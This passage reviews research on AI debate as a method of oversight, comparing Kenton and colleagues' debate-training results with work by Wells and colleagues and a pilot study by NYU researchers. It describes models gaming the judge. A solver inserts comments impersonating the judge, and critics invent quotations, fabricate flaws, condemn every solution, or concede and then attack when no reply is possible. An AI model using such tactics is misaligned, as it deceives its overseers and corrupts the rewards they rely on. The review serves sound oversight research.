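When the model chooses its own answer, researchers can test whether training also makes it more accurate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used this setup with hard mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. One copy of a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, the solver, wrote a solution, and another copy, the critic, argued against it. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that the researchers did not train, judged whether the final answer was right.

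The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest, so six favourable votes gave the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25. For comparison, the researchers trained a solver without a critic, using the same judge and number of votes. They used the correct answers only to measure the results, except in a third experiment that rewarded the solver directly for being right.

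Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Kenton and colleagues measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient,

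$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{b-aq}{\sqrt{a(1-a)\,q(1-q)}},$$

where $a$ is the share of solutions that are right, $q$ is the share that the judge approves, and $b$ is the share that are both right and approved. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose votes are unrelated to the truth. Accuracy alone could be misleading here. If 75% of solutions are right, a judge who approves nearly everything at random is right almost 75% of the time but has a coefficient near zero.

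The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% when training used the correct answers. The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap. This gain is small, and preventing the later decline matters more in practice because an overseer without the correct answers would not know when to stop training.

Some of the delay may come from slower training. To keep training stable, Kenton and colleagues used a quarter of the learning rate when training with a critic, and only half of each training batch was used to improve the solver's solutions. Both changes would make the solver slower to find tricks that fool the judge. Training a lone solver at the same slower pace would show how much the critic contributed. However, the slower pace does not obviously explain the higher peak or why the impersonation that took over the other experiment did not appear.

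Pressure to win also changed the critic, which often conceded early in training but rarely did later, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. It learned to point out skipped steps, which the judge found convincing, and to quibble about the wording of problems, which seldom won a majority of the votes.

The critic also needed a word limit. In preliminary experiments without one, its critiques became much longer and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer arguments. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think a critic trained without such restrictions will exploit the judge by default. They acknowledge, however, that a short limit can prevent the critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

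They then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. Critics began inventing quotations and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable, even though the replies became aggressive and full of capital letters. A reply can help correct false accusations, which the judge could not otherwise easily detect.

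Kenton and colleagues found that untrained critics worked no better than no critic, whereas Gould and colleagues found that an untrained critic was enough. The experiments used different models and tasks, but the method may also matter. Best-of-N selection chooses among solutions to one problem at a time. During training, a model can learn a trick, such as impersonating the judge, and then use it on every problem, so a critic may need training to counter it.

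### What eight votes reveal about confidence

The share of votes is a rough substitute for the judge's confidence because it measures only how consistently the judge reaches a verdict. If the judge assigns a solution a 55% chance of being right every time, and approves it on that basis, the solution gets all eight votes.

Eight votes are also too few to measure high consistency precisely. A judge with a 90% chance of approving a solution on each attempt will approve it all eight times in 43% of cases, compared with 92% for a judge with a 99% chance. For a judge with a 50% chance, the share of approving votes has a standard error of 18 percentage points.

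Averages over many solutions are more informative. Let $m$ be the average share of votes in favour of a solution and $a$ the share of solutions that are right. Even if every right solution received all eight votes, the average share of votes for wrong solutions would have to be at least

$$\frac{m-a}{1-a}.$$

For example, if 70% of solutions are right but the average share of votes is 90%, wrong solutions must receive an average of at least 67%, or more than five votes out of eight. This minimum rises when the reward rises and accuracy falls, as happened in training without a critic, so by this measure that training made the judge's approval less trustworthy.

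The average cannot show whether the judge was unanimous about some wrong solutions or divided about most of them. By requiring unanimity, an overseer could catch errors on which the votes were divided, but not unanimous errors. Calculating the solver's accuracy separately for each number of votes, from zero to eight, would show how well the share of votes was calibrated and whether training increased unanimous errors.

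A solution that wins six votes earns less than one that wins eight, so training rewards the solver for removing the judge's remaining doubts even when it already has a majority. Arnesen and colleagues created a similar incentive by rewarding the judge's probability directly.

### Critics that learned to exploit the judge

In *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in which the judge became less reliable. Copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B proposed and criticized solutions to competition mathematics problems, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B judged them. In the longer of two formats, the proposer answered the critique and the critic then gave the final reply.

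In that format, the judge's accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 steps of training, mainly because it rejected correct solutions increasingly often. Critics had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. They often began by agreeing that the solution appeared correct, then attacked it in their final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. A stronger judge, the same model as the debaters, developed the same problem more gradually.

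The proposer's accuracy nevertheless kept rising, and with the weaker judge it ended higher than without a critic. This is possible because training compared each solution's reward with the average for eight attempts at the same problem. If right solutions win 10% of the time and wrong ones 2%, the proposer still learns to prefer right ones, even though the judge rejects nearly everything. So a judge can be useful for training even when its individual verdicts are unusable.

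The most likely reason for the difference from Kenton's results is the word limit. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to at most 150 words, while Wells and colleagues allowed up to 768 tokens, or several hundred words. Without a limit, Kenton's critics also dominated the debate. The judge's ability probably contributed, since Kenton's critics bluffed much more once the researchers weakened the judge.

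Wells and colleagues attribute the problem to the critic speaking last and having no reward for honesty. But Kenton's critics had the same incentive, and in the main experiment they also spoke last. Neither feature is enough to make the judge unreliable without something else, such as long speeches or a weak judge. Both may still make the problem worse, and the two-faced strategy in the longer format clearly depended on speaking last.

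The difficulty of the problems could also matter. Kenton and colleagues point out that Wells's model could already solve most of its problems before training. When most solutions are right, a critic can rarely win by finding a real mistake, so it has more to gain from inventing one. In Kenton's experiment, at least a quarter of the solutions were wrong even at peak accuracy, so critics had more chances to win by finding real mistakes. Running Wells's experiment once with a 100-word limit and once with harder problems would test these explanations separately.

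Wells and colleagues based their account on a single training run for each format and judge, and describe the results as preliminary. But the failure is easy to verify from the transcripts, and Kenton and colleagues saw much the same behaviour with different models.

Kenton saw the judge approve wrong solutions when there was no critic, whereas in Wells's experiment the judge rejected right ones. Raising the threshold for approval would reduce the first kind of error but make the second worse, so an overseer needs to know which of the debaters has learned to exploit the judge before adjusting the threshold.

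### How strong the dishonest debaters have been

Good results in debate mean little if the dishonest side argues badly. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes a study that was abandoned for this reason. Five judges who could not program had to decide which of two outputs a piece of code would produce. They could use a search engine but rarely did. GPT-4-Turbo argued in the first pilot, and Claude 3 Opus argued about harder code in the second.

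| | First pilot: debate | First pilot: consultancy | Second pilot: debate | Second pilot: consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Mean probability on the right answer | 75.5% | 82% | 65.5% | 70% |

The averages for honest and dishonest consultants imply that five of the ten consultants were dishonest in the first pilot and two in the second. They also imply that judges rejected the wrong answer in all seven cases with a dishonest consultant, so the one error in consultancy was a judge rejecting an honest consultant.

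GPT-4-Turbo argued vaguely. In one case, it defended a wrong output by appealing to the "metaphorical" meaning of the code, which made the judge suspicious. Claude refused to argue when its instructions hinted at deception, and on easy questions it sometimes switched to the correct side. Harder questions reduced these problems but also led the honest debaters to make more mistakes.

Both wrong verdicts in the first pilot's debates concerned the same function. It looks like a standard method for converting a number to another base, which would return 22, but it subtracts where that method divides, so it returns 222. The resemblance could mislead a debater as easily as a judge. The pilots included only 20 debates in all, too few to show whether debate was worse than consultancy, and the researchers did not regard the results as evidence against debate.

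In some later experiments, models deceived judges more successfully. GPT-4o misled Rahman's judges in most of its dishonest consultancies about COVID-19, and Kenton's trained critics invented flaws that their weakened judge accepted. But training a model to win does not necessarily make it persist in lying. When Kenton and colleagues instructed a solver to give wrong answers, it learned during training to ignore the instruction, because solving the problem correctly was an easier way to win the judge's votes. Its accuracy recovered to about the same peak as without the instruction.

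This is reassuring about models that pursue only reward. A model that persistently aims to get a particular false answer accepted might behave differently, since it could keep defending that answer even when an honest one would be rewarded more. Kenton and colleagues call their instruction a relatively mild test and leave learned misbehaviour to future work.

The NYU researchers recommend building models that can mislead a judge consistently throughout a conversation. These models could first argue as consultants, to confirm that they can deceive the judge, and then debate equally capable honest opponents. Recording the judge's confidence in every verdict would show whether an honest opponent prevents confident errors or only makes them less frequent.
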